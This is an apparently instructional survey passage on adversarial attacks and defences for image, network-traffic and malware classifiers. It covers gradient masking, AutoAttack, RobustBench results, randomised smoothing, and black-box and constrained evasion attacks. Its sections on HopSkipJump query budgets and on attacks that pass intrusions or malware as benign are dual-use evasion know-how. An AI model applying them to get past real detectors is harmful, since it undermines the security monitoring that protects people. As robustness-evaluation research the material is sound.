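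The remaining resistance seems to come mainly from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) made the models deterministic in a white-box test and found that they had little ability to remove adversarial changes. Kassis and colleagues' low-frequency attack, in the last row of the table, gets around the randomness by spreading smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which the added noise hides less well. It limits the change with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, instead of a norm. Its result therefore isn't comparable with the others, but an attacker has no reason to stay within an L-infinity budget.

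### TRADES and accidental masking

Masking can also appear in a model whose designers added no obstacle to gradients. TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, penalises a network for giving different outputs on an image and its adversarial version. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) used it to train a small network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, changing only the random seed between runs. Two of the runs gave the following results with a budget of 8/255.

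| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable model scores higher on clean images and under PGD, but it is only about half as robust. Teams often keep the version of a model that scores highest under PGD, which here would be the less robust one.

Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight points. How often runs were unstable depended most on beta, the weight of the penalty. With 256 images per training batch, all ten runs were unstable at a beta of 1, seven at 3 and none at 6. Smaller batches and larger learning rates made instability more common. With ten classes instead of 100, only one of six runs was unstable at a beta of 1, and none were at higher values.

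In the unstable runs, the altered training images sometimes became easier to classify than the originals. The network had apparently learned to make the training attack fail without becoming robust, and its loss surface had become jagged. Li and colleagues detect this with a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

Here x′ is the image that the attack returned, x is the original and g is the gradient at x′. The first term is the largest rise in the loss that this gradient predicts for any change within the budget. The second term is the rise it predicts for the change the attack actually made. For the linear classifier, the FGSM change gives a value of exactly zero. A large value means that the predicted rise for the attack's change is far below the largest possible within the budget.

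When FOSC exceeded a threshold, the training procedure added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch (one pass through the data). Over several seeds, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0% and lowered the inflated accuracy under PGD from 27.6% to 24.5%.

Li and colleagues conclude that plain TRADES shouldn't be fully trusted as a baseline, but their results seem to support a narrower warning. At a beta of 6, only one run in ten was unstable, even with the smaller batch size of 128. Lowering the learning rate during training, as many teams do, also prevented the problem in all three runs at a beta of 3, but not at a beta of 1, where accuracy was 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack. Running Square Attack alongside PGD would have exposed all of these models.

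### Defences that have held up

Adversarial training has survived repeated testing, though with modest accuracy and only against the kind of change used in training. When Kassis and colleagues combined an adversarially trained classifier with DiffPure, their low-frequency attack reduced accuracy to 0.78%. Certified defences such as randomised smoothing give a stronger guarantee, because no attack within the certified size can succeed. However, the guarantee covers only small changes, and Kassis and colleagues note that randomised smoothing can require thousands of noisy copies per image.

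*TARO* (2026) proposes a new way of purifying images with a diffusion model and tests it against the low-frequency attack. Two standard purifiers scored 0.0%, while TARO remained substantially more robust. It also withstood adversarial examples made against another purifier, but that test is weaker because an attacker would normally target TARO directly. The direct attack averaged 20 draws, while Kassis and colleagues used 128 on the same dataset. Given how MimicDiffusion fared, it would be premature to conclude that TARO withstands strong attacks before an independent group has tested it.

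### Warning signs and what ART reveals

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed five signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker has an unlimited budget.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
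- A larger budget doesn't increase the attack success rate.

*LTD* (2021) also refers to five rules for spotting masking, and treats a breach of any one as strong evidence of it. Another common sign is that accuracy doesn't change when the attack takes more steps. If accuracy stays at the clean figure from one step to 1,000, the gradient is probably zero, but if it drops and then levels off, the attack may just have finished.

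Some researchers measure masking as a matter of degree, as in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022). In *Slope*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) compare the rise in loss that the gradient predicts for one step with the actual rise. For the four-input classifier at an epsilon of 0.10, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.21 and the actual rise is 0.27, which is reasonably close. If the loss had not risen at all, that would suggest masking.

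A tester can find most of these signs with ART by running the right attacks. Square Attack is the quickest check for a model like the unstable TRADES one, and HopSkipJump can get past rounding. `SecurityCurve` shows whether accuracy falls at large budgets, but it relies on PGD, so an unstable TRADES model would produce a plausible curve at ordinary budgets.

ART's single-number metrics are less useful, because empirical robustness relies on an attack and CLEVER relies on gradients. Goodfellow pointed out in 2018 that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate robustness. If a model contains a rounding step, for example, every gradient that CLEVER samples is zero and the score rises to its maximum. ART also has no check for faulty gradients in a long purification process, so testing a diffusion defence needs a specialised tool such as DiffBreak.

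### What defenders say in reply

Adaptive attacks take a lot of skill and effort, as defenders point out. Kassis and colleagues had to write their own gradient code and still tested only 256 images per dataset. But an attacker needs only one method that works, so the difficulty of testing a defence is a poor reason to trust it. A defence that is too complicated for its inventors to attack properly is probably a bad choice for an important system.

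A better objection to adaptive attacks is that they can't be standardised, so two defences may get different scores only because a more skilful team attacked one of them. Tramèr and colleagues agree that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. A standard test makes comparison fairer and would have caught the TRADES problem, but a standard test also produced DiffPure's inflated 70.64%. It is sensible to run a standard test on every defence, add an adaptive attack for any that is random, non-differentiable or unusually successful, and report the number of draws.

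Some defenders also say that white-box attacks are unrealistic because real attackers rarely have the weights. Wang and colleagues' resubmission scenario has a similar limit, since a login system can block an account after ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues answer that people who send spam or phishing pages can keep trying. A defender may reasonably claim robustness only against attackers with limited access, but then has to test against those attackers, and masked gradients give little protection against them. Square Attack, which did the most to expose the unstable TRADES model, needs only queries, so limiting the number of queries would hinder it more than masking gradients does.

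## The RobustBench leaderboard and the cost of robustness

Square Attack is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the standard test that Croce and Hein published in 2020. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack and ranks them by robust accuracy. It is the best record of how robust researchers have made these classifiers, though some of its scores fell when somebody tried a stronger attack.

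### The four attacks in AutoAttack

A copy of AutoAttack's documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists the four standard attacks: APGD with the cross-entropy loss, targeted APGD with a different loss, a targeted boundary attack called FAB, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. The two targeted attacks each target nine wrong classes.

APGD, the form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, starts with steps of twice the budget. When the loss stops rising, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far. Large early steps can get past obstacles that trap small ones, as in the earlier example of image B, where BIM alternated between 0.60 and 0.65. With a budget of 0.20, a step of 0.40 takes the pixel from 0.50 to its upper limit of 0.70. The next step takes it to 0.30, where the classifier is wrong. (This leaves out the momentum that APGD also adds to its steps.)

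The targeted APGD attack uses a form of the difference of logits ratio (DLR). The untargeted form is

DLR = −(Z_y − max Z_i) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

where Z_y is the correct class's logit, the maximum is over the other classes, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the others have 3 and 1, the ratio is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 20 doesn't change the ratio, so DLR avoids the vanishing slopes of cross-entropy described earlier.

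FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack) searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification. At each step it treats the classifier as linear near the current image, computes where the class boundary would then be, and moves there while staying close to the original image.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It picks a random square patch of the image, shifts the colours in it by plus or minus epsilon, and keeps the shift only if the model's output moves towards a mistake. The patches shrink as the search goes on. In the four-input classifier, each input can serve as a patch. If epsilon is 0.15 and the attack starts with the signs that are worst for the attacker, (+, −, +, +), flipping any one of them lowers the score, so the attack keeps every flip. After trying all four, it has the same change as FGSM.

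AutoAttack needs little tuning because its attacks set their own step sizes and tend to fail for different reasons. Masked gradients can stop APGD and FAB but not Square Attack, which uses random patches. Gradients usually work better than random patches against a smooth network with many input pixels. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so to save time each attack runs only on the images that are still classified correctly. An evaluation log on Hugging Face for a model with 93.27% clean accuracy lists 37 batches of up to 256 images for the first attack, enough to cover the 9,327 test images that the model classified correctly.

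Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked one model on 50 images in a small demonstration in *RobustBench*. The model's robust accuracy was 58% under ordinary PGD, 54% under APGD with cross-entropy, and 52% when APGD with DLR was added. The gap between 58% and 52% is only three images, so the demonstration illustrates the method but is weak evidence of its strength.

The company from the earlier test can run the original package on its PyTorch network directly:

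```python
import torch
from autoattack import AutoAttack

adversary = AutoAttack(lambda x: model((x - 0.5) / 0.25),
                       norm="Linf", eps=8/255)
x_adv = adversary.run_standard_evaluation(
    torch.tensor(x_test), torch.tensor(y_test))
```

The package expects pixels between 0 and 1, so the `lambda` does the rescaling that ART's `preprocessing` setting did before.

### How ART's AutoAttack differs

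ART's default set uses DeepFool instead of FAB, and its APGD attacks are untargeted by default. DeepFool minimises the L2 size of the change, which makes it a poor replacement under an L-infinity budget. For the four-input classifier, the smallest L2 change is (−0.117, +0.175, −0.058, −0.088). The change to the second input exceeds an L-infinity budget of 0.15. Clipping it to 0.15 leaves the score at 0.08, so the attack fails. An L-infinity version of FAB would find a successful change with an L-infinity size of 0.127.

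The other attacks in ART's set may still succeed on the same images, so the scores may be close. But a score from ART's AutoAttack isn't directly comparable with leaderboard scores, so a report should name the package used. A tester can see which attacks an installed copy of ART will run by creating the AutoAttack object and printing its `attacks` attribute. ART's version is still useful for models that the original package can't load.

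### What RobustBench admits

Croce and colleagues restrict the leaderboard to defences that a standard test can evaluate. A model must have gradients that are generally nonzero, must give the same output each time for the same input, and must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies. They argue that, except for defences with a proof of robustness, those that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. The rules exclude diffusion-based purification because it is random.

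Anyone can also submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the leaderboard then ranks the model by its lowest recorded accuracy. In the copy of 2 April 2026, such attacks had lowered accuracy below the AutoAttack figure for 16 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models. The difference was less than half a percentage point for 12 of these, and the table shows the other four.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Stronger attack | Same network without the add-on |
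|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | n/a |

The first three defences are add-ons to networks that were already robust. When a value inside the network is close to its average, MeanSparse replaces it with that average, which creates regions where the gradient is zero. A neural ODE block passes the data through a differential equation. All three add-ons seemed to help under AutoAttack, but under a stronger attack each model did worse than the network without the add-on. The stronger attack on MeanSparse used BPDA, and the one on the neural ODE used adversarial examples made on the original network.

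For the other 82 models, the leaderboard lists no attack stronger than AutoAttack, which may only mean that nobody has tried hard to find one. AutoAttack seems reliable for plain adversarially trained networks, but a gain of two or three points from an added component should be tested with an adaptive attack before anyone believes it.

### The current top entries

The table lists the top six models on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, ranked by each model's lowest recorded robust accuracy. A WideResNet is a convolutional network. The numbers in its name give its depth and then its width, so WideResNet-94-16 has 94 layers and 16 times the basic width.

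| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Synthetic training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% | 300 million |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 300 million |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 50 million |
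| 6 | MixedNUTS, a mixture of two networks | 95.19% | 69.71% | 50 million |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the first- and third-place models for a 2024 paper. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) also found their model the strongest of four existing CIFAR-10 models, measuring it at 74.1% in a re-run.

The leaderboard is out of date. None of its CIFAR-10 entries is newer than 2024, and as of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the last change to the code as 31 March 2025. At least three later results have higher claimed robust accuracy.

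The most convincing result comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, in which Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They report 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, both higher than the leading entry's. Their model is an ordinary deterministic network, so AutoAttack should be a suitable test for it.

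Wang reports 76.4% robust accuracy after adding a new final layer to Bartoldson and colleagues' model, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The layer compares each image with averages computed partly from other images in the same batch, and Wang acknowledges that it masks gradients. The 76.4% comes from Wang's own adaptive test, which used substitute models and Square Attack. MeanSparse also looked like an improvement until others attacked it, so Wang's result needs an independent test.

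*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy for a network that starts from random internal states and never sees an adversarial example in training. RobustBench would exclude the network because of its randomness. The paper uses a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random draws, and reports 71.29% for DiffPure under the same protocol. Kassis and colleagues have since cut DiffPure's robust accuracy far below that figure, so a good score on this test is weak evidence of robustness.

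On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the best model in Croce and colleagues' published list is a large transformer, Swin-L, with 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 has 76.52% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

Nearly all the leading models use some form of adversarial training. Madry and colleagues, whose 2018 model is still on the list with 44.04%, wrote it as a min-max problem:

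min over w of the average of [ max L(f_w(x + δ), y), for ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here w is the weights of the network f_w, and δ is the attacker's change. The inner maximization is an attack such as PGD, which searches for the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the altered images.

For the four-input classifier with an epsilon of 0.10, the attack turns (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2) and raises the loss from 0.33 to 0.60. A training step of size 0.2 on the altered input changes the weights from (2, −3, 1, 1.5) to about (2.045, −2.955, 1.036, 1.518). The smallest L-infinity change that fools the classifier on this example then grows from 0.127 to 0.135. Real training repeats this for every image, and with a ten-step attack, each weight update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

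TRADES separates accuracy on clean images from stability under attack:

min over w of the average of [ L(f_w(x), y) + β · max KL(f_w(x) ‖ f_w(x′)) ]

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities for the altered image x′ differ from those for the original. In the same example, the probability of class A falls from 0.72 to 0.55, which gives a KL of 0.062. With a beta of 1 the total loss is 0.33 + 0.06 = 0.39, and with a beta of 6 it is 0.33 + 0.37 = 0.70. A larger beta therefore makes training care more about stability. (Very small values can also lead to gradient masking, as in the unstable models that Li and colleagues trained.)

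The best beta depends on the network. Wu and colleagues found that raising it from 2 to 6 cut their transformer's clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with a beta of 3 and was 70.69% at 6, so raising beta above 3 lowered clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy.

### Larger models and synthetic images

On the leaderboard, larger models trained on the same data reach higher robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues trained three networks in 2021 with 100 million images from a diffusion model. A small ResNet reached 58.50% robust accuracy, WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38%, and WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%. Two years later, another group trained WideResNet-70-16 with only 50 million images from a better diffusion model and reached 70.69%. Image quality therefore seems to matter at least as much as quantity, though the two groups' training methods may also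 have differed.

Synthetic images help because robust accuracy on new images is much harder to achieve with a small dataset than clean accuracy is, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in the training mix and tested robustness with 40 steps of PGD. Raising the share from zero to 90% increased their transformer's robust accuracy from 56.85% to 73.77% and its clean accuracy from 77.16% to 94.40%. Their final model was also larger than their base model and needed five times as many passes through the data.

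Such training takes a lot of computation. Habibi and colleagues estimate that training Bartoldson and colleagues' best model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The model was trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the original training set contains.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated the limits of this approach by fitting scaling laws, which are formulas that predict robust accuracy from model size and the amount and quality of the data. The formulas showed that earlier leading models had used more computation than their robustness required, and predicted that robust accuracy would rise slowly and level off at about 90%.

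To find out why, the researchers showed people some of the adversarial images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some altered images no longer looked like their original class. If so, a model could get a perfect score at 8/255 only by agreeing with labels that people would reject. The human study was small, and the prediction extends the formulas well beyond 74%, the highest accuracy anyone had measured. But even if the 90% figure is off by several points, the best models still do much worse than people, and closing the gap with computation alone would probably take a great deal of it.

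### The loss of clean accuracy

Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy because it discourages the network from using small differences between classes. If thousands of pixels are each 0.02 brighter, on average, in photographs of ships than in photographs of planes, an ordinary network can combine these differences and become quite accurate. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 0.031, can darken those pixels in photographs of ships until they are darker, on average, than in photographs of planes. A robust network has to rely on larger differences.

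*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 models on RobustBench by subtracting the clean accuracy of ordinary models from that of the robust ones. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, from the best ordinary model on record and from an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

| Test | Robust models | Against the best ordinary model | Against a matching design |
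|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The measured loss in accuracy depends on the baseline. On CIFAR-10 the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy, and part of the 12-point gap comes from its better design. Bunzel found matching designs for 96 of the 98 models, but only 41 of the matches were exact. For those 41 the average loss was 7.9 points, close to the average for all 96.

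The averages also include many old models, one with a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model.

For the newest models, comparing a robust model with an ordinary one of similar design probably understates the loss in clean accuracy. Bunzel found no published clean accuracy for an ordinary WideResNet-70-16, so he used the 95.34% of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. By that measure the fifth-ranked model loses only 2.1 points, while it loses 6.3 measured against the best ordinary model. But the fifth-ranked model was trained on 50 million extra images that the WideResNet-40-8 did not have, and an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 trained on the same images might well do better than 95.34%.

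Whether the loss is worth it depends on how often attacks happen. RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. If a share q of the inputs are adversarial examples within the budget, the top robust model makes fewer mistakes overall once

1.10 · (1 − q) < 73.71 · q

where 1.10 is the difference in clean accuracy. This happens when q is above about 1.5%. Against an ordinary model with 99.5% clean accuracy, which an attacker could presumably also fool every time, q has to be above about 7%. Both figures treat all mistakes as equally costly. A bank that loses far more from a successful fraud than from a false alarm could justify a robust model at a much lower rate of attack.

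### Other norms and natural changes

Robust accuracy at L-infinity 8/255 is little evidence of robustness to other kinds of change. On CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value by 0.5, about 16 times the L-infinity limit. The L-infinity limit allows an attacker to shift all 3,072 values by 8/255, a change with an L2 size of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Because each budget allows changes that the other forbids, a defence can be robust under one and fail under the other.

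RobustBench ranks models separately for the L-infinity and L2 norms, and the two rankings contain mostly different models. In Croce and colleagues' list, the best L2 entry has 84.97% robust accuracy and the best L-infinity entry has 73.71%, but that doesn't mean the L2 model is more robust.

An attacker can use whichever change works, so the relevant figure is the share of images the model still classifies correctly under every attack. The separate scores don't determine this share. If 60 out of 100 images survive an L-infinity attack, 65 survive an L2 attack and 50 survive an L1 attack, anywhere from 0 to 50 may survive all three. A tester has to attack the same images in each norm and count those that survive every attack, as in the earlier comparison of two libraries.

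Training against several norms at once helps, but in Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 experiments, networks trained this way were less robust to each kind of change than networks trained for that kind alone. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, in a simple statistical setting, more robustness to one kind of change must mean less robustness to another.

Robustness to attacks also doesn't guarantee robustness to bad weather. Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog lowers contrast across the whole picture, and the robust models may depend more on contrast because they make less use of fine detail. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption. One L-infinity model in their list scores 82.82% on the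 full set of corruptions, against 73.46% for the ordinary model. A network designed to handle corruptions scores 92.78%, so the corruption ranking is more useful for anyone worried mainly about weather or poor cameras.

### Tested and certified robustness

The leading figures are all upper bounds on robust accuracy. One model on the CIFAR-10 list also has a proven lower bound of 32.24%. Its tested robust accuracy is 32.64%, so at most 40 of the 10,000 test images remain in doubt. But it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. For now, a user at this perturbation budget can choose a model that probably resists attacks on about 74% of images or one that provably resists them on about 32%.

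Randomised smoothing, which takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of an image, offers proofs for larger networks. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that no change with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, p_B is the probability for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

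For the four-input classifier with σ = 0.25, about 82.7% of noisy copies of the example get class A. Φ⁻¹(0.827) is 0.943, so R is 0.25 × 0.943 = 0.236. This equals the L2 distance to the boundary that the Carlini-Wagner attack found. The guaranteed radius equals the true distance for a linear classifier but is usually smaller for a deep network.

The number of noisy copies limits the guarantee, because the tester has to estimate p_A from them. If all 100 copies of an image get the same class, p_A is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is 0.38 for σ = 0.25. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is still only 0.95.

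These radii are too small for the leaderboard's main test. An L2 guarantee covers every L-infinity change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 only if R is at least 1.74. Raising σ to 1 would lower the required p_A to about 96%, but the noise's standard deviation would then equal the whole range from black to white, and a network can recognise very little through noise that strong.

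## Attacks on traffic classifiers and road signs

RobustBench tests models against an attacker who has the model's weights and can change every pixel. Someone trying to get an intrusion past a company's network monitor, or to make a car miss a stop sign, usually has neither advantage. The model runs on a machine the attacker can't access, and the altered input still has to work as a connection, a program or a road sign.

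### Attacking without the weights

An attacker who can see the model's probabilities can measure the slopes that a white-box attacker would calculate. In the four-input classifier, raising the first input from 0.60 to 0.61 raises the probability of class A from 0.7211 to 0.7251, a slope of 0.40. Dividing this slope by the probability and changing the sign gives −0.56, which matches the slope of the loss calculated earlier from the weights.

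Estimating a gradient takes many queries. For a model with four input values, it takes five, one for the original input and one with each value shifted. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a full gradient takes 3,073 queries, and a 50-step PGD attack would take more than 150,000. ZOO saves queries by updating only a few pixels at a time. Square Attack doesn't estimate the gradient and, as configured in AutoAttack, stops at 5,000 queries per image.

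Many systems return only the final class. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to attack such a system efficiently. Their attack starts from an input that the model already gets wrong, such as the original image blended with a lot of random noise, and repeats three steps:

1. A binary search between this input and the original finds the boundary where the class changes.
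2. At the boundary, the attack tries small random shifts and notes which ones leave the input misclassified. It adds those shifts, subtracts the others and averages the result, which gives an estimate of the direction that leads away from the correct class fastest.
3. It takes a step in that direction, and halves the step until the new input is misclassified.

Suppose the attack on the four-input classifier starts at (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3), which scores −1.05 and is therefore in class B. The binary search stops at (0.41, 0.59, 0.50, 0.30), an L2 distance of 0.269 from the original. If the random shifts give the right direction, a step of 0.269 leads to (0.28, 0.79, 0.43, 0.20). The next binary search ends at a distance of 0.243, close to the smallest possible change of 0.236.

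Step 2 takes 100 queries in the first round and more in later ones. The table gives the median L2 size of the change for undefended networks. Boundary Attack is an older label-only method that moves at random and discards every move that takes the input out of the wrong class, so it makes no use of most failed moves.

| Test | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
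| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, one chosen class | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

Larger images and targeted attacks need far more queries, but on CIFAR-10 an L-infinity version of HopSkipJump fooled the classifier on about 70% of images after 1,000 queries, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. Limiting the query rate doesn't help much against an attack that needs so few queries. Chen and colleagues note that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so 1,000 queries would have taken about half a minute. Looking for many nearly identical queries from one customer seems a better defence.

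A transfer attack avoids most queries to the real model because the attacker searches on a substitute. It works to the extent that the two models' slopes agree. If a substitute for the four-input classifier has weights of (1.5, −2.5, 1.5, 1), all its signs match the real model's, and FGSM on the substitute finds the best L-infinity change for the real model. If the substitute's last weight is −0.5, FGSM moves the last input the wrong way. The real score then falls by 4.5 per unit of epsilon instead of 7.5, and the smallest epsilon that works rises from 0.127 to 0.211.

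| Route | What the attacker needs | Queries to the real model | In ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | The probability of each class | Thousands per image; one per colour value for each full gradient | ZOO, Square Attack |
| Labels only | The final class | About 1,000 for small images and any wrong class; 20,000 or more for large images and a chosen class | HopSkipJump, Boundary Attack, GeoDA |
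| Transfer | A similar model, or data to train one | None per adversarial example, but one per training example if the real model has to label the data | Any white-box attack, run on the substitute |

Trusted-AI's *ART 1.7.0* added GeoDA, another label-only attack. For a transfer test, the tester wraps the substitute and the real model in ART, generates adversarial examples on the substitute and passes them to the real model's `predict` method. If the attacker has no data, ART's model-extraction attack can help build the substitute from queries.

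### Encrypted network traffic

Companies and internet providers classify traffic to manage their networks and spot intrusions. Encryption hides the contents, so classifiers must rely on the size and timing of packets. Maarouf, Sattar and Matrawy (2021), in *Evaluating Resilience of Encrypted Traffic Classification against Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, used ART to test such classifiers. They trained a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and three kinds of neural network on two public datasets. One has 14 classes, covering activities such as chat, streaming and file transfer, each with and without a virtual private network (VPN). The other has six classes of traffic over SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The test sets had 3,752 and 2,936 records. Each model used five features: the connection's duration, and the longest and average gaps between packets in each direction.

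The researchers then ran ZOO, PGD and DeepFool. They show F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, in bar charts and describe the changes in words. The neural networks did better than the simpler models on clean traffic, and all three attacks lowered performance significantly. On the SSH data, the neural networks withstood ZOO and PGD better but DeepFool less well. When the researchers split the first dataset into VPN and ordinary traffic, which roughly halved the training data, the simpler models withstood all three attacks better. The researchers' conclusion that neural networks are more resilient on average therefore seems to depend on the data.

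PGD and DeepFool need gradients, which a decision tree doesn't have, and the paper doesn't explain how these attacks were applied to the tree. It also doesn't describe any check that the altered records could come from a real connection. Suppose a connection has gaps of 10, 20 and 60 milliseconds between its packets. The longest gap is 60, the average is 30 and the duration is 90. An attack that changes these three numbers independently, as it would pixels, might lower the longest gap to 25 and leave the average at 30, but the average gap can't be longer than the longest one.

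### Why the features can't change freely

A real attacker changes the features by changing the packets. The sender can delay a packet or pad it with extra bytes, up to the largest size the network accepts. But the sender can't shrink a 1,400-byte packet to 120 bytes without losing part of its contents, or send a packet before the application has produced it. So it is easier to make a chat look like a video stream than the reverse.

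Features can also depend on each other. A traffic record often stores the protocol as three columns, for TCP, UDP and ICMP, and exactly one of them must be 1. The protocol also limits which services and status flags are possible. A gradient step can easily produce an invalid record, such as one with 0.6 for TCP and 0.3 for UDP.

Attackers who alter programs face an equivalent problem. Detectors for Android malware mostly use yes-or-no features, such as whether an app asks for a particular permission. *REPLICANT* (2026) explains that turning a feature on means adding the corresponding code, while turning one off may mean removing code that the malware needs. Researchers therefore distinguish feature-space attacks, which edit the list of features, from problem-space attacks, which edit the program. Even a problem-space attack can change what the program does. *Tarallo* (2025) attacks detectors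 that monitor a program's calls to the operating system, and reports that altered malware kept its original behaviour in 89% of cases. An evasion rate that doesn't exclude the other 11% counts some broken programs as successes.

ART has some attacks for such data. Version 1.7.0 added LowProFool, for tabular data, and an attack on Windows malware classifiers that adds data to a program file or uses the file's spare space. LowProFool is designed to make changes that are hard to notice, but the altered records may still be impossible, so a tester has to check them.

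### Are valid attacks weaker?

Attacks designed for images lose most of their effect when the altered inputs must follow the rules of network traffic. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven standard attacks on a neural network trained with NSL-KDD, an intrusion-detection benchmark. Up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples broke the rules for protocols, services and yes-or-no features. After the researchers discarded these, their measure of damage to the classifier fell by 52% to 99.8% for most attacks. PGD, FGSM and BIM did badly because they change every feature.

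These figures don't show that the classifier is safe, because the filter discards invalid examples only after the attack has finished, and a sensible attacker would search among valid ones from the start. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on CatBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, which classified 99.3% of 1,000 network connections correctly. The researchers ran attacks with and without a repair step that rounds whole-number features and keeps exactly one category active, as well as A2PM, a method built for tabular data.

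The table gives two success rates. "Any change" is the share of all 1,000 connections whose predicted class changed. "Passed as benign" is the share of the 737 non-benign connections that the attack moved into the benign class, which is what an intruder wants.

| Attack | Any change, no repair | Any change, repaired | Passed as benign, no repair | Passed as benign, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
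| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% | 100% | 12.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% | 100% | 48.3% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A2PM | n/a | 89.2% | n/a | 84.5% |

Without the repair, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. With it, success fell by about half. But A2PM, which respects the format of the data throughout, beat the repaired attacks easily and took 0.17 seconds where HopSkipJump took more than three minutes. (ZOO failed completely, as one would expect against decision trees.)

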